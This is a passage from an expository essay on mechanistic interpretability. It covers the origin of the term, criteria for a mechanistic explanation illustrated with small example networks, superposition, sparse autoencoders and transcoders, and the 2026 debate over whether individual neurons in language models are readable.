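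According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, philosophers in this tradition have tried to capture how scientists use the word "mechanism" and have mostly avoided strict necessary and sufficient conditions. Machamer and his co-authors confined their claims to neurobiology and molecular biology. A strict definition for neural networks needs a separate argument.

### How "mechanistic interpretability" got its name

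Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace the history of the term "mechanistic interpretability" in *Mechanistic?*. Chris Olah coined it, and it first appeared in public in 2020, in a series of articles by OpenAI researchers about image-recognition networks. At the time, interpretability in computer vision mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a classification. Many researchers had begun to doubt these maps, and Olah has confirmed that he wanted a name to distinguish his team's work on circuits from them. Some of the team later moved to Anthropic, and in 2021 they compared their work to turning a compiled program back into human-readable source code.

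When this group switched from images to language, it entered a field that already existed. Researchers in natural language processing had been publishing studies of what neural networks represent since about 2016. Many of the newcomers came from outside the field because they worried about catastrophic risks from AI, and until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers. Established researchers complained that the newcomers were rediscovering old results. Saphra and Wiegreffe think this history explains why the term now has four meanings:

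- In the narrow technical sense, it means research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network which explain how the input leads to the output.
- In the broad technical sense, it means any research that describes a model's internals.
- In the narrow cultural sense, it means research by the community that grew up around Olah's work and AI safety.
- In the broad cultural sense, it means all interpretability research, especially on language models.

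The cultural senses can classify work inconsistently. A popular guide by the researcher Neel Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic interpretability, but not the paper Nanda credited for the technique. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that researchers also had practical reasons to adopt the fashionable label, including attracting grants and students.

Only the narrow technical sense requires much of the explanation itself. Some researchers want to make it stricter, so that an explanation must cover the whole causal path from input to output. Induction heads, for example, are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern. Given "ABABA", they attend to the "B" that followed an earlier "A". The stricter definition would also require an explanation of how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it gets from the earlier "B" to predicting another one. Saphra and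 Wiegreffe note that this definition would exclude most of the field's early work.

### Four conditions

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a definition that doesn't depend on who did the research. An explanation of a neural network counts as mechanistic interpretability if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation is about the neural network alone, which takes in tokens and returns probabilities for the next one. A chatbot is a larger system that also includes a procedure for choosing tokens, and it may include a search tool or several models working together. The condition excludes explanations of what the whole system does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that this reflects how the field happened to develop, since people could look for causal mechanisms in whole systems too. The condition also has a drawback, because people use systems, and studying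 one model may not explain a group of them any better than studying one bird explains a flock.

An ontic explanation refers to things that really exist. The claim that the aether pushed a bottle, which then pushed a pen off a desk, describes a chain of causes but isn't ontic, because there is no aether. This condition is hard to apply to neural networks because nobody has an independent list of the features a model contains. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow an argument that philosophers use to defend belief in electrons. If an explanation keeps predicting the activations at each layer, and interventions on those activations have the expected effects, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the features it refers to weren't at least roughly real. That seems reasonable, but it means researchers can't check whether a feature is real independently of whether the explanation works.

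A causal-mechanistic explanation goes step by step from cause to effect. This rules out correlations, such as predicting ice cream sales from shark attacks, and purposes, such as saying that the heart exists to pump blood. It also rules out general laws. "All metals expand when heated" is true of a hot metal rod, but the mechanistic explanation is that heat makes the atoms vibrate more, which increases the average distance between them. An explanation also isn't mechanistic if it names a real component but gives no steps, such as saying that a cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms.

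The last condition, falsifiability, gets the least discussion. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), says only that an explanation should yield testable predictions. The claim that an attention head is involved in grammar predicts very little. A claim that would be easier to falsify is that the model will often write "the keys is" without that head.

### Same outputs, different mechanism

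An explanation can have the right form and still be wrong about the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish two ways in which an explanation E can be faithful to a model M over a set of inputs D. Let sᵢ be the activations that E predicts at layer i, and let xᵢ be the activations that M actually has there. Then, for inputs in D:

- E has behavioural faithfulness if the output of E ≈ the output of M.
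- E has explanatory faithfulness if sᵢ ≈ xᵢ at every layer i.

Network B, the alternative to network A that used direct connections from input to output, shows why the difference matters. It has one hidden unit, h = ReLU(a − b), and its output is 2h − (a − b), where the direct connections supply the second term. It always produces the same output as network A, but with different activations.

| Input (a, b) | Network A: h1 and h2 | Network B: h and direct path | Output of both |
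|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3) | 2 and 0 | 2 and −2 | 2 |
| (3, 7) | 0 and 4 | 0 and 4 | 4 |
| (9, 4) | 5 and 0 | 5 and −5 | 5 |

Suppose our explanation is "subtract each number from the other, replace any negative result with zero, and add". It has perfect behavioural faithfulness to both networks but explanatory faithfulness only to network A, because on (5, 3) it predicts a zero where network B has −2. As with Ashby's relay circuits, no one could tell from the outputs alone which network is in the box. Anyone who can change the internals can find out by setting the first hidden unit to zero on (5, 3), which changes network A's output to 0 and network B's to −2.

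An explanation can describe a network's steps correctly and still fail the formula sᵢ ≈ xᵢ if the formula is taken literally. If we double the weights into h1 and halve the weight out of it, network A still works by the same steps, but h1 is now 4 on the input (5, 3), so an explanation that predicted 2 would not match. Researchers therefore have to specify how the terms of the explanation translate into activations. The theory of causal abstraction gives conditions under which a simple causal model counts as a faithful simplification of a more detailed one.

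An explanation can match a network's activations perfectly and still be too long to be useful. A complete log of the network's calculations on an input matches the activations exactly, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that it even amounts to a formal proof that the network gives the resulting output. A useful account has to be much shorter than the log and still get the steps right.

### Hard cases

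Ayonrinde and Jaburi classify only some kinds of interpretability result by name. The table applies their conditions to seven common ones.

| Result | Model-level | Ontic | Causal-mechanistic | Falsifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Probe | yes | uncertain | no | yes |
| Steering vector | yes | uncertain | in part | yes |
| Scaling law | yes | yes | no | yes |
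| Model's written reasoning | no | uncertain | no | yes |
| List of labelled features | yes | uncertain | no | yes |
| Circuit diagram | yes | if tests support it | if tests support it | yes |

The causal-mechanistic condition does most of the excluding, and falsifiability does none.

Many saliency maps use the gradient of the output with respect to the input. Networks A and B compute the same function, so this gradient is the same in both, and a map based on it can't tell their mechanisms apart. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) gives a more realistic case. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, the image model CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. A saliency map that highlights the label doesn't explain why CLIP relied on it instead of the fruit. Researchers who studied the model's internals found neurons that respond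 to both images and text, which made the mistake much easier to understand. Rabiza accepts that saliency maps may not be complete mechanistic explanations, but values them as a way to find candidate parts of a mechanism.

Probes examine a model's internals. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read some property off the model's activations. Its success shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. For example, if network A had a third hidden unit, ReLU(a), with a weight of zero into the output, a probe could read positive values of a off this unit perfectly, even though the unit would have no effect on the output.

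Harding (2023), whose criteria Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt, therefore sets three requirements before activations h(x) count as representing a property Z:

- Information: h(x) is informative enough about Z for a probe to work. Formally, the mutual information I(h(x); Z) is high enough.
- Use: removing that information makes the model worse at tasks that depend on it.
- Misrepresentation: researchers can insert the information into a run where Z is absent and make the model treat the input as if it had Z.

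A probe tests only the first of these, and sometimes fails to do even that. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that many probes used without proper experimental design seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones.

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to make its writing more cheerful. Adding it is an intervention, so it provides causal evidence that a probe lacks. But the researchers may still not know what normally produces those activations, or how later layers turn them into cheerful words. The vector is evidence for a mechanism, and perhaps one piece of it. Kästner and Crook are more inclusive. They count representation engineering, in which researchers look for high-level concepts in activations and try to control them, as mechanistic interpretability, even though it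 was introduced as an alternative.

Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's loss from quantities such as its number of weights and the amount of training data. They can be precise, but they are general laws, like the law that metals expand when heated, and two models with the same loss could work quite differently inside. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count it as a virtue when an explanation appeals to general laws. A scaling law could therefore strengthen a mechanistic account, but it can't replace the steps in that account.

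The model's own written reasoning fails the model-level condition, because it exists only when software picks tokens one at a time and feeds them back into the network. It also leaves out how the network computed each word. But reasoning written before the answer can be part of the causal chain of the whole system. The network computes the answer from a context that includes the reasoning, so changing the text can change the answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore go too far, at least for this kind of reasoning, when they suggest treating models' often unreliable explanations of themselves as "epiphenomenal", or as having no effect on the outcome.

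A list of labelled features has the opposite problem, since it names internal parts but not how they affect one another. Rabiza describes how Anthropic researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split a layer of 512 neurons in a small model into more than 4,000 features, with labels such as DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human evaluator who didn't know which were which found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. This is evidence about how well people can understand the features, but it doesn't establish whether the model uses them. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that establishing this takes resource-intensive causal tests.

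Circuit diagrams come closest to what Machamer and his co-authors had in mind, because they show the parts and the arrows between them. One of the best early examples describes how the image model InceptionV1 detects curves. Olah's team traced the relevant connections back through five layers and more than 50,000 weights. Roughly, simple edge detectors combine into detectors for lines and early curves, which combine into detectors for full curves. One of the researchers then set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow this description, and its curve detectors responded much like the trained ones.

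Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test, meaning one that a false description would probably have failed. Without some such test, a circuit diagram doesn't count as a mechanistic account, because its arrows must stand for influences that somebody has checked and its labels must describe what the parts really do. Many diagrams also cover only part of the path from input to output. These can fairly be called mechanism sketches, the term philosophers use for accounts that leave out some of the structure.

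### Objections

Some philosophers might object that a neural network isn't a mechanism. As Rabiza explains, Craver required a full mechanistic explanation to include every causally relevant part. A network is a mathematical object that a computer simulates, and a list of its weights omits the physical machine. Rabiza replies that we can treat an account of a network as a mechanism sketch that omits the hardware on purpose, or treat the network as a functional mechanism, whose parts have defined roles that many kinds of hardware could perform. Philosophers already describe Turing machines, which are purely mathematical, as functional mechanisms. The hardware rarely matters to someone who wants to know why a language model produced one word rather than another, but it does matter if a self-driving car's processor is too slow to recognise an obstacle in time.

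Others think the four conditions are too narrow. For Kästner and Crook, research is mechanistic if scientists combine methods to break a system into functions, assign those functions to parts, and test and revise the result. A probe or a saliency map can contribute to this, and they argue that an account can be useful without describing individual weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reply that they aren't ranking kinds of research and that many kinds should flourish, but that different kinds shouldn't share a name. The two views are compatible if Kästner and Crook are describing a research programme and Ayonrinde and Jaburi a finished explanation, since a probe can be part of the programme without being the explanation.

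Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) object to contrasting behaviour with mechanism in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. Researchers find out what needs explaining by studying behaviour, and a model's mistakes can reveal how it works. If a model could add long numbers except when it had to carry a digit several times, we might suspect that it handles the digits separately. Networks A and B leave no such clues because they never make a mistake. Real models make many mistakes, so behavioural evidence can rule out some candidate mechanisms, but it won't necessarily leave just one.

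Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one true set of parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one. In neural networks, a sparse autoencoder finds coarser or finer features depending on the experimenter's choices. Many researchers see this as a sign that they haven't yet found the true features. Williams and colleagues would instead judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps people understand, predict and change what the network does.

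Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the best explanation depends on what the reader already knows and wants to do, and they quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision." But they also believe that each network contains one ideal explanation, which people try to match in their own explanations. These two views are hard to combine, but the small networks suggest that the reader's purpose determines how much detail an explanation needs, not whether the detail is correct. "It computes a distance" is true of both A and B, and that is enough for someone who only wants to predict outputs. Someone who wants to know what happens when a hidden unit fails needs more detail, and "it adds two one-sided differences" is true of A and false of B.

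Nor does this kind of pluralism help when two detailed explanations contradict each other. *Evaluating Explanations* describes how two teams produced seemingly valid explanations of the same model, on the same algorithmic task, that could not both be true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose several criteria for choosing between rivals. One is that an explanation should be hard to vary. They score an explanation E by

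hv(E) = log P(data | E) − k(E),

where the first term measures how well E fits the data and k(E) measures how complicated it is. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise this score. Someone could defend the wrong account of network B by adding an exception for every activation that didn't fit, but each exception would make the account more complicated. The score depends on how we measure complexity, so it still requires judgement.

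The hardest objection to answer concerns what it means for a network to represent something. Williams and colleagues complain that researchers use "feature" for two things: a pattern of activations inside the model, and what that pattern is about, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Separating the two makes each easier to ask about, but it doesn't settle what makes a pattern represent cats instead of cat-shaped things. Harding's requirements help because a pattern meets them only if the model uses the information. But if every cat-shaped thing in the test data is a cat, both labels may meet the requirements. Some philosophers look instead for a match between the structure of the activations and the structure of the things they represent.

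This uncertainty affects the labels more than the steps. If a is today's temperature and b is yesterday's, we might say that h1 in network A represents how much warmer it has become. If a and b are bank balances, the same unit represents something else. In both cases h1 subtracts b from a and replaces a negative result with zero, so the same account of how the network reaches its output is correct. In a language model, researchers usually have to work out the labels and the steps together, so a wrong label can easily lead to a wrong account of the mechanism.

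## What the parts are: neurons, features and superposition

Researchers must decide what the parts of a language model are before they can label them, and they disagree about this. Neurons are the obvious candidates because they are already separate units in the network's design. In network A, which computes |a − b|, each hidden neuron also has a plain description. Many neurons in larger networks seemed to have no such description, so most researchers began to look for features, which are properties that a network may represent with a pattern across many neurons. In late 2026, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that the field had given up on neurons too early.

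### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Chris Olah's team, which traced the curve detectors in the image model InceptionV1, also found a neuron in that model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated, and monosemantic if it responds to only one.

A polysemantic neuron makes a poor part for a circuit diagram. Suppose the cat-and-car neuron has a large positive weight into a later neuron that detects wheels. That weight makes sense when the picture shows a car, but it also raises the wheel detector's activation when the picture shows a cat, which anyone who labels the first neuron "car" will miss. Unless something else cancels the effect, the wheel detector will fire at cats.

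Neurons can be polysemantic even in a network that has enough of them for everything it represents. For example, the activations of two neurons might go up by (2, 1) for a cat and by (1, 2) for a car. Both neurons respond to both cats and cars, but no information is lost, because the activations n1 and n2 give the strength of "cat" as (2n1 − n2) / 3 and the strength of "car" as (2n2 − n1) / 3. The neurons are polysemantic because the feature directions don't line up with individual neurons. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes this from superposition, in which a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. Two neurons give two dimensions, so they would have to represent at least three features to be in superposition.

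### Three features in two numbers

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) developed the explanation of polysemantic neurons that much of the field adopted. If a network has more features to represent than neurons, it can give each feature its own direction in activation space and let the directions overlap slightly.

For example, a network can store three features in two numbers by using directions 120 degrees apart:

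- cat = (1, 0)
- car = (−0.5, 0.87)
- tree = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores several features at once by adding their directions. It reads one back by multiplying the stored pair of numbers by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding the results.

| Active features | Stored pair | Readouts for cat, car, tree | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
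| cat and car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| cat, car and tree | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only "cat" is active, the other two readouts should be zero but are −0.5. This error is called interference, and a ReLU removes it because it is negative. With two features active, only those two remain after the ReLU, but at half their proper strength. With all three active, the directions cancel to zero, so the network stores nothing.

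How useful the scheme is depends on how often features are active together. If each of the three is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, only about 1% of the inputs that activate any of them activate more than one. If each is active half the time, the figure is about 57%.

Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Gradient descent can therefore produce superposition without anyone designing it. But the experimenters chose the features and how often they occurred, so these experiments can't establish whether a large language model uses superposition, or in which layers.

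Large models have more room for superposition. Two directions picked at random in 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small's residual stream, typically overlap by about 0.04 (1/√768), compared with 0.5 in the triangle. A stream of that width can hold far more than 768 nearly separate directions. But the overlaps add up. If 100 other features are active at strength 1, their combined interference with any one readout is typically about 0.36. A network can therefore store many features this way only if few are active at once.

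### Sparse autoencoders

If networks use superposition, researchers need a way to recover the directions that represent features. From 2023 their main tool was the sparse autoencoder. *Methodological disaster zone*, on the website of Stanford's Christopher Potts, spells out the tool's underlying assumption that a network stores at least some of its features as directions that may overlap. The autoencoder should then give each of these features its own place in a longer list.

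A sparse autoencoder takes in a list of activations, x, and computes:

- f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
- x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The list f is usually several times longer than x, and each entry gives the strength of one candidate feature. Each column of W_dec is the direction for one feature and has length 1, so x̂ is a sum of directions, weighted by the entries of f, plus a constant. Gradient descent adjusts all four sets of weights to lower

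loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

while the language model's own weights stay fixed. The first term measures how badly x̂ matches x. The second is a charge for using features, and λ sets how heavy the charge is.

The penalty is needed because there are many ways to rebuild the same activations. In the triangle, the pair (1, 0) equals 1 × cat, but it also equals 2 × cat + 1 × car + 1 × tree, because the three directions cancel when added in equal amounts. Both versions have zero error, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training favours the first. The penalty also makes the autoencoder slightly underestimate features. If λ is 0.1 and only "cat" is active, the loss is (1 − f)² + 0.1f, which is lowest at f = 0.95 instead of 1. Many later versions drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the largest entries instead.

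The output for the last word of "We drove across the Golden Gate Bridge" might be a list of 16,000 numbers, all but 50 of them zero. The largest might be 6.2, for feature 9,103. The features have no labels at first, so a researcher, or more often another language model, reads the passages where feature 9,103 is strongest and suggests one, such as "San Francisco landmarks".

These features are often much easier to label than neurons, but they have several faults as the parts of a mechanistic account.

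The features a researcher finds depend on how long they make the list. In Anthropic's small model with 512 neurons in its MLP layer, a short list contained one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A longer list had three, including one for base64 strings that encode ordinary text, an effect called feature splitting. All four features may be reasonable descriptions, but nothing in the method shows which list matches the divisions the model uses.

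Another fault, feature absorption, results from the loss function's penalty on feature strength. Suppose a model represents the word "short" by adding two perpendicular directions, each with strength 1, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. Using a separate feature for each direction incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single feature that points halfway between them can reconstruct the same activations with a strength of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. Training therefore tends to produce a feature for "short" that includes the first letter, and the general "starts with S" feature stays inactive on that word. A researcher who trusted the general feature's label would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent the first letter of "short".

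The list also changes between training runs. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the autoencoders' random starting weights. When each list had about 131,000 features, only 30% matched across runs. If a feature appears in one run but not the next, it is hard to argue that it is one of the model's own parts. Sparse autoencoders can even produce readable features from networks with random weights.

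The features also don't capture everything in the activations. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when researchers replace one layer's activations with a reconstruction from the best autoencoders of the time, the language model usually predicts text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq thought few people outside the field realised this, partly because papers reported the change in loss on a linear scale. On that scale, a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as one from 4.5 to 5.0, although it is much worse.

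Some researchers question whether directions are the right thing to look for. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly he applied it. He also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated one. Neither should happen if a vector's direction always represented one concept and its length represented how much of that concept was present. These results show that a label given to a vector at one strength may be wrong at another. But Hewitt had to search for these vectors, so they don't show that the model represents its own concepts this way.

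### Replacing the computation, or dividing the weights

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network but not how the network gets from one point to the next. Transcoders try to describe that step. Their equations are nearly the same, but a transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output, again using few features at a time. Researchers can then replace the layer with the transcoder and trace how features in one layer affect features in later ones. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, the LessWrong user nuppal (2026) also trained transcoders for GPT-2's attention, with around 10 to 20 query or key features active for each token. However, a transcoder only has to match the layer's output. A version with a direct path from input to output could imitate network A perfectly by using network B's method, which starts from a difference and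 corrects it. It would have behavioural faithfulness to the layer without explanatory faithfulness.

Other researchers decompose the weights instead of the activations. The weights between two layers form a table of numbers, W, and a training procedure splits it into simple tables that add up to it (W = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …). Each piece reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. The procedure favours pieces that matter only on some inputs, so that keeping the ones that matter on a given input and removing the other pieces barely changes the result. For the four weights into network A's hidden units, a single piece is enough. It reads a − b and sends that number to h1 and its negative to h2. On (5, 3) it sends 2 and −2. Decomposing the weights therefore gives one part here, where treating each neuron as a part gives two. This approach is attractive because the pieces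 have to add up to the model's own weights, whereas a transcoder is a separate network that may work differently from the model.

### The case for neurons

All these methods require researchers to train something new before they can study the model. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this training is mostly unnecessary. He was part of the OpenAI group that made polysemantic neurons famous, so he was also arguing against his own earlier work.

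Cammarata says that he and Olah misread the evidence. He now says the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, according to a Newsroom America article (2026) summarising reporting by MIT Technology Review. He also re-examined the circuit he and Olah found in 2019, which first introduced superposition. In it, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and they thought the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. To his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

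Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. When Cammarata retrained the network with newer architectural improvements, but with the same size and training data, he judged 99–100% of that layer's neurons easily interpretable. He then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300 and found that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, where a larger one had several for particular kinds. If networks put unrelated features in the same neuron when they run out of neurons, the smallest versions should instead have been the hardest to interpret.

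For language models, his main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They count neuron poles, which require some explanation. In most recent models a neuron computes two numbers from the residual stream, called the gate and the up value, and combines them:

activation = SiLU(gate) × up

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. If the gate is 3, SiLU(gate) is about 2.9. Multiplying that by an up value of 2 gives an activation of 5.7, and an up value of −2 gives −5.7. The neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the stream, so positive and negative activations push the stream in opposite directions. Each sign is a pole, and Cammarata treats the two separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he and his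 colleagues don't yet understand 2–4%.

Earlier studies found neurons much less interpretable, but they used different models and scoring methods, so the figures don't measure how much neurons themselves have changed. Anthropic's 2023 study of its small one-layer model rated how well a person could explain each neuron on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. The 90% is best treated as a broad pointer, which is how Cammarata describes it. He says it depends on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations the rater includes. For example, a neuron that fires strongly at the Titanic also fires weakly at stories of other voyages and at steam engines.

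Cammarata is interested in why different things share a neuron. Under superposition the grouping would be nearly arbitrary, because the network would combine features that rarely occur together. He proposes recursive generalization instead, in which a neuron develops new meanings from its old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

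This explanation risks being "easy to vary", in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, because if each new meaning only has to resemble the previous one, a determined reader can connect almost anything to anything. Watching a neuron during training is a better check, because if the meanings were packed arbitrarily, there would be no reason to expect "diy" to appear between "iy" and "do it yourself". Cammarata reports that the pattern has held everywhere he has seen, but establishing how common it is would require a count over randomly chosen neurons.

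#### Testing the descriptions

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), quantified some of this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

They first tested how many neurons matter at once. On each token they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the others to zero. This removed 92.2% of those activations and raised the loss by 2.9%. If the original loss were 2.0, it would rise to about 2.06, and the typical probability of the correct token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%. The result supports interpreting a neuron mainly by its strong activations, as Cammarata does, since the weak ones together contribute fairly little. But as Bushnaq warns, a small rise in loss can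 be equivalent to losing a good deal of training.

Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's activity into what they call modes, based on which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than any other. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. One neuron in their appendix responds to Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

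Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, and the researchers tested the descriptions in several ways:

- In the detection test, a judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- In the simulation test, the judge used the description to estimate the neuron's activation token by token where it fires strongly. Putting these estimates in place of the switched-off neuron recovered 73% of the damage that it was possible to restore.
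- In the synthesis test, a model used the description to write new text. The neurons fired more strongly on this text than on anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is limited evidence that the descriptions are accurate, because random text is an easy comparison. A neuron for tennis and a neuron for sport in general would both be easy to tell from random text, so a judge could do well even if one were described as the other. The simulation result is stronger evidence because the estimates had to work inside the model, where a description that gave the right topic but the wrong timing would have done badly. However, it leaves more than a quarter of the restorable damage unexplained. Anyone combining hundreds of these descriptions in one explanation would need to know whether the errors cancel or build up.

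#### What a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, came to a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel (John's). In both cases, it makes the model more likely to say "John", though it looks as polysemantic as the cat-and-car neuron when judged only by its inputs.

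Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The same neuron could still have different meanings in different sentences, since it could add one concept in one sentence and the opposite in another by changing sign. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, and making the model get a fact wrong generally required changing many of them. But these neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still follow what each contributed.

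### How many neurons there are to read

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the LessWrong account inneratom-ai (2026), repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons per token each model needed to stay within that limit. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning every token passes through all of the weights.

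In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number that had to stay on grew about 20-fold.

| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
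| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The choice of model also made Goodfire's headline figure look better. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that every token passes through, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. The experiment kept 7.8% of the active neurons in the chosen experts, but about 18% when the shared expert's neurons are included. When inneratom ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same loss, which is still a smaller share than any of the Gemma models needed.

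In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. When inneratom sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting. This may not be true of Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on which token it receives, and inneratom has not yet checked.

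These counts don't measure whether a neuron's meaning is clear, and inneratom plans a separate study of Cammarata's 90% figure. Keeping a model's predictions almost intact on all kinds of text takes many neurons, but explaining one answer may take far fewer. Inneratom credits the research lab Transluce with showing in 2025 that neuron circuits can be both sparse and faithful.

Neurons may also work in combinations that single labels miss, and Cammarata concedes that this is an open question. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) describes a method that splits MLP activations into small groups of neurons that fire together. In Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, these groups were better than sparse autoencoder features for steering the model, and related features often shared some neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness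 and Interpretability* compares the most important neurons in AlexNet, an image network from 2012, with the patterns that account for most of the variation in its activations. The patterns gave more complete explanations, and people in a user study found them easier to interpret. Cammarata could reply that he expects messy neurons in early architectures, but the result is a reason not to generalise from recent models to all networks.

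The choice of text matters too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026) asked what documents Goodfire had used and suggested trying gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. A neuron description that works on ordinary web pages could fail on a jailbreak, and people want to understand language models largely because of how they might behave in unfamiliar situations.

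### Superposition between the neurons

The evidence for readable neurons doesn't rule out superposition elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that a typical well-trained transformer uses something like superposition to compress features in its residual stream, but not in its MLP neurons. She restricts the claim to models close to full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't have to compress anything.

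Part of Linsefors's argument is that superposition is more useful in the stream than in the neurons. In GPT-2 small, 36,864 MLP neurons across 12 layers all read from and write to a stream only 768 numbers wide. She also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, because interference from the stream would add to interference within the neurons, and she doubts that correcting the resulting errors would be worthwhile. Her remaining evidence comes from VPD, Goodfire's method for decomposing weights, which found fewer active pieces in the MLP layers than there were neurons. One would expect more pieces if the layers were carrying out many more computations than they have neurons.

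Linsefors and Cammarata can therefore agree about neurons and still expect trouble with the connections between them. To find how strongly one neuron affects a later one through the stream, we multiply the direction the first writes by the direction the second reads. With thousands of neurons sharing 768 dimensions, most pairs will overlap a little by chance. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study these accidental connections in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, and explain that even a perfect list of features wouldn't remove them, because the features still have to pass through the narrow stream. Two features that never occur together can have a large weight between them that does nothing useful. A mechanistic account has to describe connections as well as parts, and a researcher who had labelled every neuron correctly could still infer many false connections from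 the weights alone.

### What "legible" has to mean

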